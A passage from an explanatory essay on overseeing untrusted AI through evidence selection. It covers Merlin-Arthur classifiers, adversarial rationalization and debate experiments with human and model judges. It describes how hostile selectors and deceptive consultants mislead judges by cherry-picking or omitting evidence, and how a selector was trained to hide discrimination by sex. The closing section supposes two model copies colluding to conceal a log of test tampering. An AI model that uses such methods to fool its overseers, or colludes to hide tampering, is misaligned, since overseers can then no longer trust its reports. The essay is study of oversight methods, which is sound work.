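Their trained counterfactual selector also misled people. In one review that was positive about a beer's appearance, the factual selector chose "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention". The counterfactual selector chose "really light body like water", a genuine phrase from the review that describes how the beer feels in the mouth. The researchers showed excerpts to paid volunteers and reminded them that some were meant to trick them. For hotel cleanliness, the counterfactual excerpts still led people to the wrong sentiment 69% of the time, often by quoting remarks about another aspect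 of the hotel. So the training protects only the judge that went through it. A person who takes over as judge faces a hostile selector that has practised misleading judges, without comparable practice at resisting it.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) turned the game into something an operator can measure. The names come from the theory of interactive proofs. Merlin is the helpful selector, Morgana is the hostile one, and Arthur is the judge. A single Arthur handles all the possible answers and may reply "Don't know!". *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes the design as closely related to debate. In a debate the judge hears both sides, but Arthur sees one excerpt at a time and must decide without knowing who sent it.

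Arthur trains on a weighted sum of two penalties. The first is high when he gives the right answer a low probability after seeing Merlin's excerpt. The second is high when he gives the right answer and "Don't know!" a low combined probability after seeing Morgana's excerpt. The weight γ sets how much Morgana's excerpts count, and the researchers kept it above one half because they wanted good soundness.

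Pictures of boats and islands illustrate the effect. Both kinds of picture contain sea and sky. Without Morgana, Merlin can show a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, and Arthur learns this code and is always right. When Morgana joins, she shows Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat, and he answers "island". Since he can't tell who sent a patch, he learns to reply "Don't know!" to all patches of sea and sky, including Merlin's. Merlin can then succeed only by showing something that Morgana cannot find in the other kind of picture, such as part of the boat.

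An experiment with handwritten digits had the same result. When Arthur trained with Merlin alone, he made few mistakes even when Merlin's pixels carried little information about the digit. When Morgana was added to the training, Merlin's pixels became informative, but Arthur made more mistakes when he saw very few pixels. His lower accuracy was closer to what is possible with so few pixels.

### What the two error rates guarantee

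Wäldchen and colleagues used a quantity they call precision to measure how informative Merlin's excerpts are. Merlin shows an excerpt from one record, and a second record is drawn at random from all those that contain the same excerpt. Precision is the probability that the two records have the same right answer, averaged over the records Merlin might start from. If there are two equally common answers, a precision of 0.5 means that the excerpts are uninformative by themselves.

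Precision is hard to measure directly because a passage long enough to be useful rarely appears in more than one document. Measuring completeness and soundness requires only a test set with known answers, so the researchers looked for a way to infer precision from them.

The argument is simplest if Morgana is perfect, meaning that she finds a misleading excerpt whenever a record contains one. If we exclude every record for which Merlin fails to get the right answer from Arthur or Morgana gets a wrong one, Merlin's excerpts completely determine the answer for the rest. All remaining records that contain the excerpt Merlin shows for one of them must have the same answer. If two had different answers, Morgana could show Merlin's excerpt from one for the other and get a wrong answer, so we would already have excluded that other record. A perfect Morgana is feasible for a small table, such as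 a census record with 14 columns, because a computer can try all 3,432 selections of seven columns. It cannot try every selection from a long document.

For an imperfect Morgana and the full set of records, Wäldchen and colleagues proved this bound for questions with two possible answers:

precision ≥ 1 − εc − (κεs/α) / (1 − εc + κεs/(αB))

- εc is the completeness error, the share of records for which Arthur fails to give the right answer on Merlin's excerpt.
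- εs is the soundness error, the share for which Morgana gets a wrong answer. Both errors use the figure for whichever answer has the worse one.
- B is the number of records with the commoner answer divided by the number with the rarer one.
- κ, the asymmetric feature correlation, is high when some set of excerpts is spread over many records with one answer but crowded into a few records with the other.
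- α compares Morgana's ability with Merlin's. It looks only at records that contain one of Merlin's successful excerpts, and divides Morgana's success rate for the wrong answer by Merlin's for the right one.

The next table assumes error rates of 5% and equally common answers (B = 1). Its last column converts precision into bits of information, where one bit would settle the answer.

| κ | α | Guaranteed precision | Guaranteed information |
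|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
| 6 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.13 bits |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.03 bits |

The measured error rates are the same in all three rows, but they support a strong guarantee in the first row and almost none in the last.

A small invented dataset illustrates κ. It has two classes of seven images. In the first class, six images each show a different fish and the seventh shows six fruits. In the second class, six images each show one of those fruits and the seventh shows all six fish. Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur classifies the images accordingly. This fails only for the two images with six objects, which are also the only ones Morgana can exploit, so both error rates are one in seven. But each fish appears in exactly one image of each class, so seeing it doesn't indicate the class, and precision is 0.5. Here κ is 6.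 With 99 fish and 99 fruits, both error rates would fall to 1% and precision would still be 0.5.

Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Neural Concept Verifier* that nobody has a general way to find κ or α for real data. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that κ cannot exceed the number of possible excerpts in a record, but for four reports out of 20 this limit is 4,845, which is far too high to be useful. They instead assumed that both factors are modest. In their tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the measured precision was always above the resulting bound, which supports the assumption for very simple images. They also conjecture that a high κ that is hard to detect will be hard for Merlin and Arthur to exploit.

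### Precision does not protect against a hostile selector

The bound applies to the helpful selector's excerpts and measures their precision by the naive belief. Four passes from a safe system's file therefore have a precision of 0.84. The danger of accepting any four passes shows only in the judge's soundness error, which is almost 100%.

The fish and fruits are the opposite case. Merlin's excerpts are worthless by themselves, but even a perfect Morgana can fool Arthur on only one image in seven. A high κ is therefore a problem for someone who wants to treat the excerpt as an explanation, but the error rates are enough for someone who only wants to know how far to trust the verdict. Suppose two answers are equally likely and a selector always argues for the same one. If it convinces the judge 95% of the time when that answer is right and 5% of the time when it is wrong, then an answer the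 judge accepts is right 95% of the time.

A low α matters for both purposes because it means that Morgana has missed excerpts that would have fooled the judge. In an extreme example by Wäldchen and colleagues, images of one kind have a few coloured pixels whose values add up to a fixed number. Each of these images has a counterpart of the other kind that contains the same pixels among many more. Merlin can show all the coloured pixels of a sparse image, and Arthur checks the sum. To fool him, Morgana must find pixels in a crowded image that add up to the same number, and no efficient general method for doing this is known. Arthur's soundness would therefore look high in a test, even though misleading excerpts exist and a selector with a better search could find them.

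An untrusted selector may well be more capable than any model the operator trusts to play Morgana. If the test adversary finds only one in five of the misleading excerpts that the real selector could find, a measured soundness error of 2% means a true error of 10%. Wäldchen and colleagues raise the same concern about hiring. They imagine a rule that requires commercial hiring systems to have high completeness and soundness, and an auditor who checks soundness with their own Morgana. The check works only if the auditor's Morgana has as much computing power as the hiring department's Merlin.

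An operator can narrow the gap by giving the adversary many attempts per record and access to the judge's probabilities, which the real selector may not have. It also helps to run a separate search on each record instead of training a network to play Morgana. Such a network has little to learn from once Arthur is hard to fool, and Wäldchen and colleagues found that its training could then diverge. If Arthur later developed a weakness, the network needed time to adapt, while a separate search on each image could find the weakness at once. A high soundness score against a trained network may therefore only mean that the network has stopped learning.

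The test records also have to resemble the real ones. Wäldchen and colleagues correct for this by adding two amounts to each measured error. The first covers sampling noise and is about 4.7 percentage points for 1,000 test records at 95% confidence, or 1.5 points for 10,000. The second covers any difference between the test records and the real ones, and an operator rarely knows how large that is.

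### A selector with something to hide

Wäldchen and colleagues also tested the method on a selector with its own incentive to mislead. They trained Arthur on census records to accept men and reject women, as a discriminating employer might. Merlin could show him only one entry from each record. The "sex" entry would give Arthur the answer directly, but the researchers penalised Merlin for showing it, which gave him an incentive to conceal how the system decided. At first they removed "marital status" and "relationship" from the records, because these are closely tied to sex.

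When Morgana's excerpts did not count, a moderate penalty was enough to make Merlin hide the entry. He showed the level of education for men and the weekly working hours for women. Arthur ignored the contents of these entries and based his decision on which one he received. The system still discriminated accurately, and an inspector would have seen only a respectable reason for each decision. Morgana could fool it by showing working hours for men and education for women.

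When the researchers then required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin could no longer both discriminate and hide it. Under the same penalty, Merlin went back to showing "sex". When they nearly tripled the penalty, Merlin hid "sex" again, but Arthur was then right only 45% of the time, which is close to chance.

Ordinary methods for explaining classifiers gave no such protection. The researchers trained classifiers on the same task with an extra incentive to make "sex" look unimportant. Six common explanation methods then stopped giving that entry much weight, although every classifier was more than 98% accurate.

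The result was less clear when "marital status" and "relationship" were available. Under the high penalty, Merlin avoided "sex" and mostly showed "relationship", and Arthur was right 71% of the time. This agrees with the theory, since someone's recorded relationship is informative about their sex. But even with a sound judge, a close substitute can hide what a system is doing, and a person has to recognise the substitute in the excerpts.

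The experiment is good evidence that hostile training removes hidden codes, because education and working hours served only as a code. It is weaker evidence about an untrusted language model, because Merlin had a single, known objective and could show only one of a dozen entries, which Morgana could search as easily as he could.

### Correlations that the selector creates

Sea and sky became signs of boats and islands only because of how Merlin chose his patches, just as full stops can become a sign of positive reviews. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* tested whether judges learn such correlations. In one experiment, a selector's only goal was to keep about 10% of each beer review, so its choices were more or less random. A judge trained on these excerpts was right about 95% of the time on its training reviews. A second judge, trained on full reviews, was right only about 58% of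 the time on the same excerpts. The excerpts therefore contained little real information about the verdict, so the first judge must have relied on something else.

The first judge may have partly memorised its training excerpts, which would explain why it did not do well on new reviews. The researchers' stronger evidence comes from an attacker, a second selector that searches each review for an excerpt that will make the judge return the opposite verdict. If the judge has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker shows it a full stop from a negative review. This worked very often against a judge trained with an ordinary selector, so that judge had learned patterns that the attacker could use against it.

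To repair the judge, the researchers trained it to give each verdict a 50% probability whenever the excerpt came from the attacker. This removed the incentive for the judge to rely on full stops and for the helpful selector to show them. The attacker's success rate fell to about 50%. The helpful selector's choices also overlapped more with the words that people had marked as relevant. The largest gain in the standard overlap score was nine points, from 48.8 to 57.8.

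An attack success rate of 50% is expected when a judge must pick one of two verdicts from a meaningless excerpt. But in a working pipeline, a hostile selector would still cause the wrong verdict half the time. Arthur avoids this because it can answer "Don't know!" instead of picking a verdict.

### From pixels to concepts and documents

The original Merlin-Arthur classifier worked on small images and short tables. Turan and colleagues extended it to large photographs by having the selectors choose concepts instead of pixels. A separate model first describes the photograph as a list of concepts, for example by scoring how well each phrase in a fixed vocabulary matches it. Merlin and Morgana then each choose 32 concepts, and Arthur names the object from those alone. The table compares this method with the pixel version on three collections of photographs.

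| Photographs | Completeness, pixels | Soundness, pixels | Completeness, concepts | Soundness, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.3% | 96.3% | 83.3% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | 35.1% | 99.7% | 67.0% | 99.9% |
| COCOLogic | 42.6% | 97.7% | 75.4% | 97.9% |

Switching from pixels to concepts mainly improved completeness. In the pixel version on CIFAR-100, Arthur almost never answered wrongly when Morgana selected the evidence, but it rarely answered correctly when Merlin did. Soundness was measured against a small network trained alongside Arthur, so the figures don't show how well Arthur would resist a stronger search for misleading evidence. The concept model must also be trusted, because neither selector can show Arthur anything that model doesn't detect.

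Turan and colleagues also tested whether the training stops a judge from relying on accidental patterns in the data. In their artificial scenes, an irrelevant detail such as a grey cube always accompanied one class in training but not in the final test. When every training image had this flaw, hostile training hardly helped. Accuracy was 94.2% with three classes, against 95.0% for a comparable classifier without hostile training, and 92.2% against 90.7% with seven. When 1% of the images were free of the flaw, hostile training did better in both cases, with 97.1% against 94.8% for three classes and 94.7% against 92.7% for seven. Morgana can only exploit a misleading detail if some training records contain it together with a different answer. If a misleading kind of document never appears in those records, the training won't teach the judge to ignore it.

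*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Arthur is the language model. To build the excerpts, a program hides one part of the document at a time, such as a sentence, and records how this changes Arthur's probabilities. Merlin then hides the parts Arthur needs least, and Morgana hides the parts whose removal is most likely to make Arthur answer wrongly. Arthur learns to answer from Merlin's version and to decline to answer from Morgana's.

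*Bounding Hallucinations*, Parcalabescu's plainer account of the same work, gives an example from a supplier contract. A buyer reports a defect by signed letter 15 working days after finding it. One clause allows 10 working days, and another requires the notice to be in writing. Morgana removes the first clause and leaves the second. Because the buyer met the remaining condition, an untrained model answers that the notice was in time. A trained model should detect that the text it receives sets no deadline, which it can do without being told that a clause was removed.

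On three sets of questions, with models of one to four billion parameters, the training reduced wrong answers on Morgana's documents by 25 to 60 percentage points compared with instructing the model to decline. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it reduced them by 2 to 50 points, with about the same accuracy on the original documents. Nobody had to label examples as unanswerable, because Morgana generates them automatically. Morgana also generates new ones at each step based on Arthur's current weaknesses, whereas a fixed collection would cover only the mistakes Arthur was making when it was assembled.

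Parcalabescu defines soundness more strictly than Wäldchen and colleagues did, because a language model may have memorized the answer. Arthur must decline to answer when given Morgana's documents, and even a correct answer counts against him. This makes sense when the aim is to test whether he used the document.

The bound that Deiseroth and colleagues report leaves out κ and α, so it corresponds to the most favourable row of the table above. Parcalabescu argues that approximate selectors only make the guarantee more cautious. That is true of Merlin, since a weak Merlin lowers completeness, but a weak Morgana misses misleading excerpts, which makes both the measured soundness and the guarantee too high. Parcalabescu reports that the program's choices agreed closely with an exhaustive search over possible selections, which is some reassurance. Hiding one sentence at a time can still fail when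 a document states the deciding fact twice, since hiding either statement alone changes little. This Morgana also only removes evidence for the right answer. It doesn't search a long record for the passages that best support a particular wrong answer, as a selector with its own aims might.

### Records with real evidence on both sides

Many records contain genuine evidence for both answers, and a hostile selector can quote the evidence for the wrong one. Chang and colleagues tested their selectors on book and electronics reviews that listed both pros and cons. Between 72% and 76% of the words the counterfactual selector chose were in remarks that supported the opposite verdict. If the judge learns to distrust such remarks, it may also reject them in reviews where they support the right verdict.

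*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* argues that the judge will still lean the right way despite this objection. Training pulls the judge's confidence in "positive" towards 100% when the helpful selector shows a positive remark from a positive review, and towards 50% when the attacker shows the same kind of remark from a negative review. If such remarks are equally common in both kinds of review, the judge's confidence settles halfway, at 75%. If they are ten times as common in positive reviews, it settles at about 95%. The judge's confidence therefore never falls below 75% as long as positive remarks are at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

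This training preserves the judge's accuracy with a helpful selector but works poorly when the selector may be hostile. A remark that is equally common in both kinds of review is like the four passes, which a selector can find whether or not the system is safe. The judge should be at 50% after seeing such a remark, but this training leaves it at 75%.

Arthur can reply "Don't know!" to such a remark instead. He can also learn how much evidence to require. A judge that requires five failures before it answers "unsafe" will not be misled by the two in a typical safe system's file. It does worse on close cases, such as the 4.3% of safe systems that happen to have five or more failures, and on questions where the length limit leaves too little room for the evidence it needs. The operator can adjust the balance between these drawbacks by changing the weight on Morgana's excerpts, since a higher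 weight makes the judge decline more often.

The theory also assumes that every record has exactly one right answer, and the two-answer bound does not cover a verdict such as "conflicting", which Xu's judges often failed to give. An operator could add "conflicting" as a third answer, and a helpful selector could then support it by showing a strong passage from each side. But a hostile selector could make a file of 18 passes and two failures look conflicting by showing one of each. To resist this, the judge would have to know how much unseen evidence there was on each side, and it cannot be trained to infer that from one pass and one failure.

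## Letting an opponent choose evidence too

An opponent who has read the same file can show the judge what a selector left out. The reports a selector hides to get the verdict "safe" are the ones an opponent arguing for "unsafe" would most like to show. Debate could therefore remedy omission even if neither side is honest, provided they want opposite verdicts.

Suppose the selector may show up to four of the 20 test reports, and the opponent may then show up to four more. A typical safe system has 18 passes and 2 failures, so the selector shows four passes and the opponent shows both failures. Because the opponent would have shown more failures if there had been any, the judge can infer that the other 14 reports are passes, and should be 99% confident that the system is safe. A typical unsafe system has 8 failures, so the opponent shows four, and the judge's confidence that the system is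 safe should fall to 12%. A judge who answers "safe" whenever the opponent shows fewer than four failures will classify 87% of safe systems and 98% of unsafe ones correctly. The judge could only guess from the selector's four passes alone, so all the information comes from how many failures the opponent can show.

The opponent therefore has to know the whole file. If it has read only ten of the reports, picked at random, it will often find fewer than four failures, and a judge who assumes the opponent has read all 20 will call 38% of unsafe systems safe. The opponent also has to be allowed to show enough reports. If it may show only one, it can find a failure in 88% of safe systems' files, so the judge learns very little from a single failure. Finally, the judge has to weigh the two excerpts correctly. A judge who treated four passes and two failures as a random sample of six reports would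 be only 24% confident that the typical safe system is safe, and would reject it.

### When the judge has time for only two facts

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) worked out how much an opponent can help a listener who has little time. In their model, each of five facts favours one of two verdicts, and the right verdict is the one at least three facts favour. Two speakers know all five facts and want opposite verdicts. They can show only facts that favour their own side, and they can't lie. The listener has time for two facts in total and announces beforehand which combinations will win. The five facts can favour the verdicts in 32 different ways, and Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rules that give the wrong verdict in the fewest of them.

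When a single speaker shows two facts, the obvious rule is to accept any two that favour its side. The speaker then wins wrongly in the ten cases where exactly two facts favour it. The listener makes fewer mistakes if it puts facts 1, 2 and 3 in one group and facts 4 and 5 in another, and requires both facts to come from the same group. A speaker with three favourable facts always has two in the same group, so it still wins whenever it should. It wins wrongly only in the four cases where it has exactly two favourable facts and they share a group.

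If each side instead shows one fact, a listener who merely counts will nearly always see a tie. But when the two sides take turns, the listener can demand a particular reply:

| First speaker shows | Opponent wins only by showing |
|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

If the first speaker shows fact 3 and the opponent replies with fact 1, the reply implies that fact 4 favours the first speaker. This rule leads to three errors. The first speaker wrongly wins when only facts 1 and 2 or only facts 3 and 4 favour it, and wrongly loses when only facts 1, 3 and 5 do. When both sides must speak at once, neither can respond to the other, and even the best rule leads to more errors than there would be with a single speaker.

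| Who shows the facts | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One speaker, any two facts accepted | 10 |
| One speaker, best rule | 4 |
| Both sides at once, best rule | 5 on average |
| Both sides in turn, best rule | 3 |

Most of the improvement comes from a demanding rule, and adding an opponent removes one more error. That gain can disappear if the rule has to make sense to people. Glazer and Rubinstein imagine facts about five cities, two in the Far East and three elsewhere. The best debate rule that refers only to this division requires the opponent to answer a Far Eastern city with the other Far Eastern city, and a city elsewhere with another city elsewhere. This rule makes seven errors, while requiring a single speaker to show two cities from the same group makes only four.

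People seem to draw conclusions from which reply a debater chooses. The researchers asked 58 students to imagine a debate about which of two television channels was better, with one expert report for each weekday. The other side had quoted Tuesday's report, and the students could reply with Wednesday's or Thursday's, both of which supported their side. About 69% thought Wednesday's was the better reply, although the two reports were equally informative. Replying with Thursday's would suggest that Wednesday's was unfavourable.

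A small change to the rules removes every error. The first speaker names three facts that it says support its side, without showing them, and the opponent wins only by revealing one that doesn't. The listener has to look at no more than one fact.

This would also work for the 20 test reports, where a judge had no way to verify a tally such as "16 of 20 passed". The selector could list, by number, 16 reports that it says are passes, and the opponent could try to show the judge a failure among them. If the opponent has read the file and wants to win, an unchallenged list is as good as 16 passes that the judge has read. The judge would then be right about 96% of safe systems and 95% of unsafe ones after reading at most one report. But if the opponent is careless or is working with the selector, a false list will go unchallenged.

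### From pixels to people

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one successfully, so that an AI trained to win debates would learn to tell the truth. In their first experiment, a judge had to identify a handwritten digit from only a few pixels. The debaters saw the whole image and argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal, but they couldn't misreport a pixel. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% in debate, and with four it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The result made the idea plausible, but each image has only one right answer and every pixel is easy to read.

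Debate took longer to succeed with text. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) write that in early trials, one- or two-turn debates between people about reading-comprehension questions did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reported the first clear success. Nineteen people at New York University, most of them experienced competitive debaters, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters had read a science-fiction story of about 6,300 tokens, and the judge had not. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including at most 250 quoted from the story. A lone consultant, who defended the right answer half the time, had twice the space. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but each extra round slightly reduced the judge's score.

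Khan and colleagues used similar stories but had language models debate. The debates always had three rounds, and in each round a model wrote 16 versions of its argument and submitted the one that another model rated most persuasive. The table shows how often judges in the two studies chose the right one of two answers.

| Study | Debaters or consultant | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
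|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | People | 84% | 74% | about 50% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | about 50% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The 50% figures are inferred from the judges' opening guesses, which in 91% of debates gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

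Debate beat consultancy in three of the four rows. The exception was GPT-4 in 2023, probably because the model was bad at deceiving judges. Judges with a GPT-4 consultant were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants defending the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

### What a verified quote guarantees

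In both studies, software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly. A match doesn't show who is speaking, whether the next sentence retracts the statement, or whether a stronger passage elsewhere supports the opposite conclusion. Kenton and colleagues used the same kind of check. They had to ask their models for "passages" because asking for "quotes" often produced dialogue, and a character may be lying or mistaken.

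Showing judges more verified text didn't necessarily help them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and human debaters 3.5%, yet judges did better with the debaters. An unanswered claim can be informative in a debate because the opponent had a chance to refute it.

Khan and colleagues also had the models supply only quotations, only arguments, or both. Model judges did best with quotations alone, in both consultancy and debate, and worst with arguments alone. Arguments gave the side with the wrong answer more ways to persuade the judge. This is a reason to build pipelines in which the selector passes on text without explaining it, at least when the judge can understand the passages unaided.

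Judges' errors are the best direct evidence that omission was the problem and that an opponent helps with it. Khan and colleagues examined every case in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge had been unable to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. These consultants quoted passages that seemed to support them and avoided the ones that would have proved them wrong. Judges asked for contrary evidence but often couldn't tell whether a consultant was hiding it or none existed. The figure corresponding to this 74% was 52% in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*.

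The most common cause of a wrong verdict in debates was that the debater on the right side used the evidence poorly. This happened in 67% of the failed debates that Khan and colleagues examined, and in 46% of those in the earlier study. Often the debater didn't quote a sentence in the story that would have settled the question. So an opponent with full access to the record still can't be relied on to find the page that matters, and a longer record would make that page harder to find. In about a quarter of the failed debates with model debaters, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with short quotations. In a quarter of the failed debates between people, the judge made the mistake of stopping after one round, before either side could answer the other.

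Since weak debaters cause many of the errors, stronger ones should improve debate. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters with the right answer gained more than their opponents. Making consultants more persuasive, however, made judges less accurate. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people had the same two effects in the earlier study. The trend may not continue, though. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* acknowledges that its debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies, in which case some of the judges' success was due to the liars' mistakes.

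### Is the hidden text an artificial obstacle?

Kenton and colleagues also objected that hiding the text makes the judge's weakness artificial, so they tested nine tasks with different kinds of gap between debaters and judge. Three used an article that only the debaters could read. In the others, which included mathematics, logic, science questions and questions about images, the judge saw the same material as the debaters but differed from them in ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater or consultant, and four models of different strengths were the judges.

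Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks, though the margin varied. Compared with a judge who simply answered the question, the results depended on the kind of gap:

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Same text for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better than answering alone | Worse than answering alone |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
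| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

The large benefits of debate didn't carry over to the image questions, where it made no clear difference compared with answering alone. So the objection is sound for supervising superior reasoning, but the results with hidden articles are the relevant ones for a judge who sees only an excerpt.

In the same tests, every judge did best when it read the whole article itself. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story, so debate closed only about three-fifths of the gap between no help and full access. If a trusted judge can read the record, an operator should probably choose this simpler remedy over adding an opponent.

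### When the selector is usually right

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, call consultancy a weak baseline for debate, because a judge who hears both sides would be expected to do better than one who hears only the wrong side half the time. They also reject judge accuracy as the measure of an oversight mechanism, because a judge who believes everything would be very accurate with a model that is usually honest but would give the model no reason to stay honest.

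They propose to measure how much better a model does by arguing for the truth:

score difference = log(confidence in the right answer when the model argues for it) − log(confidence in the wrong answer when the model argues for that)

The typical safe system has 18 passes and 2 failures. A judge who treats any excerpt as a random sample becomes 84% confident in "safe" after seeing four passes, and 94% confident in "unsafe" after seeing only the two failures. The score difference is −0.12, so a selector would do slightly better by misleading this judge. If an opponent takes part and the judge interprets the two failures correctly, the judge is 99% confident in the right answer and 1% in the wrong one, whichever side the model is on, and the difference is about +4.5.

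Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this measure on 100 school mathematics problems. Some of the arguing models had a calculator and the judge, GPT-4o mini, did not, so the gap between them didn't involve a hidden text. Debate produced the largest score difference. Consultancy did worse than giving the judge no help, and worse than a single argument that the judge couldn't question. The conversation seems to have given the consultant more chances to manipulate the judge, though results from one small judge model are weak evidence for a general rule.

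Kenton and colleagues addressed the weak baseline by also considering cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On the tasks with a hidden article, it chose the right answer 88% of the time. Judges who heard only this model were more accurate overall than judges who also heard an opponent, because the opponent talked them out of some right answers. But when the model chose the wrong answer, judges noticed far more often if they also heard an opponent.

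Which of these matters more depends on what the operator does with the verdicts. In an invented example, a selector is right 88% of the time, and a judge without an opponent accepts 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. With an opponent, the judge accepts 88% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. The opponent lowers the judge's accuracy from 85% to 83%, but raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 89% to 93%. An operator who acts only on accepted answers would want the opponent, especially if the selector might choose its wrong answers deliberately.

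### Judges that check the objection, and judges that only report it

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested newer models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. Nothing was hidden from the judge. A strong model proposed a solution and defended it, and the judge decided whether it was correct. In the debate version, a second copy of the strong model examined the solution, then argued that it was right or wrong. The table shows how much this critic improved the judge's score, which gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

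| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

Both pairs failed because the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it had little to contribute. The judges also tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. When gpt-oss-20B heard only the proposer, it had checked the solution itself in 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, that share fell to 31%, whereas the three successful judges kept checking.

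One programming problem asked for a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total of subtree sizes. The proposer's program treated some impossible totals as possible. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs, found no problem and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that a tree with n nodes has a total of at least 2n − 1, so three nodes can't have a total of 3. The judge then worked out the bound, traced that input through the program and rejected the program. In another problem, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks in which it wrongly stated that the code had a special case for 0, and dismissed the objection.

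Both objections were specific enough for the judge to check, as is a failing test report that an opponent produces from the selector's list of passes. The weaker judges were too ready to accept an opponent's bare claim that the excerpt was unrepresentative.

Elasky and colleagues also tried ending the debate after the critic's first message. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge's verdicts matched those from full debates 94% to 99% of the time, so one independent look at the record may provide most of the benefit. But the study covers only five pairs of models, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions.

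### Judges who already have an opinion

The readers of the science-fiction stories started with no view of the answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested people who already had views, using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease, and half were sceptical of those views. Each judge first decided whether a claim was true, then spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or a single consultant, and decided again.

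| Judges | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. It had a clear advantage over consultancy for mainstream judges, but its 4.7-point advantage for sceptical judges could have been due to chance. Judges who started out wrong ended up right 75% of the time when a lone consultant defended the truth. Judges who started out right ended up wrong about half the time when the consultant defended the falsehood. Debate mostly protected judges from being talked out of a correct belief. Mainstream judges were talked out of one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

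A judge may also start with a belief about the selector. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people who knew that a model was usually right. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered hard questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban while chatting with GPT-3.5. Those who also read a short debate, with one argument for each answer, were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%. Neither group did better than the model alone, which was right 75% of the time. Longer debates with replies might have helped more.

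In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 people GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time, and about 20 minutes to research each question online. Half also received the model's suggestions for what to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Many said this was because they had found nothing to contradict it, although they lacked the expertise to know where to look. An opponent who has read the record should be better at finding contradictions, but a judge who trusts the selector may still discount what the opponent finds. The researchers knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than by listening to a leading model that chose its own answer.

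### Evidence that neither side wants to show

Debate reveals a hidden passage only if one side gains by showing it. Suppose the file of test reports also contains a memo saying that the test equipment was faulty and all 20 results are meaningless. The right verdict is "don't know". If that verdict counts as a loss for both the selector and the opponent, neither will mention the memo. The judge will read passes from one and failures from the other, and may return a confident verdict based on worthless tests.

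Better scoring helps in some cases. If "don't know" counted as half a win for each side, the side likely to lose would do better by showing the memo. But scoring doesn't help with a passage that would hurt both sides in some other way. Two copies of the same model, though competing over the verdict, might both leave out a log showing that the model had tampered with the tests.

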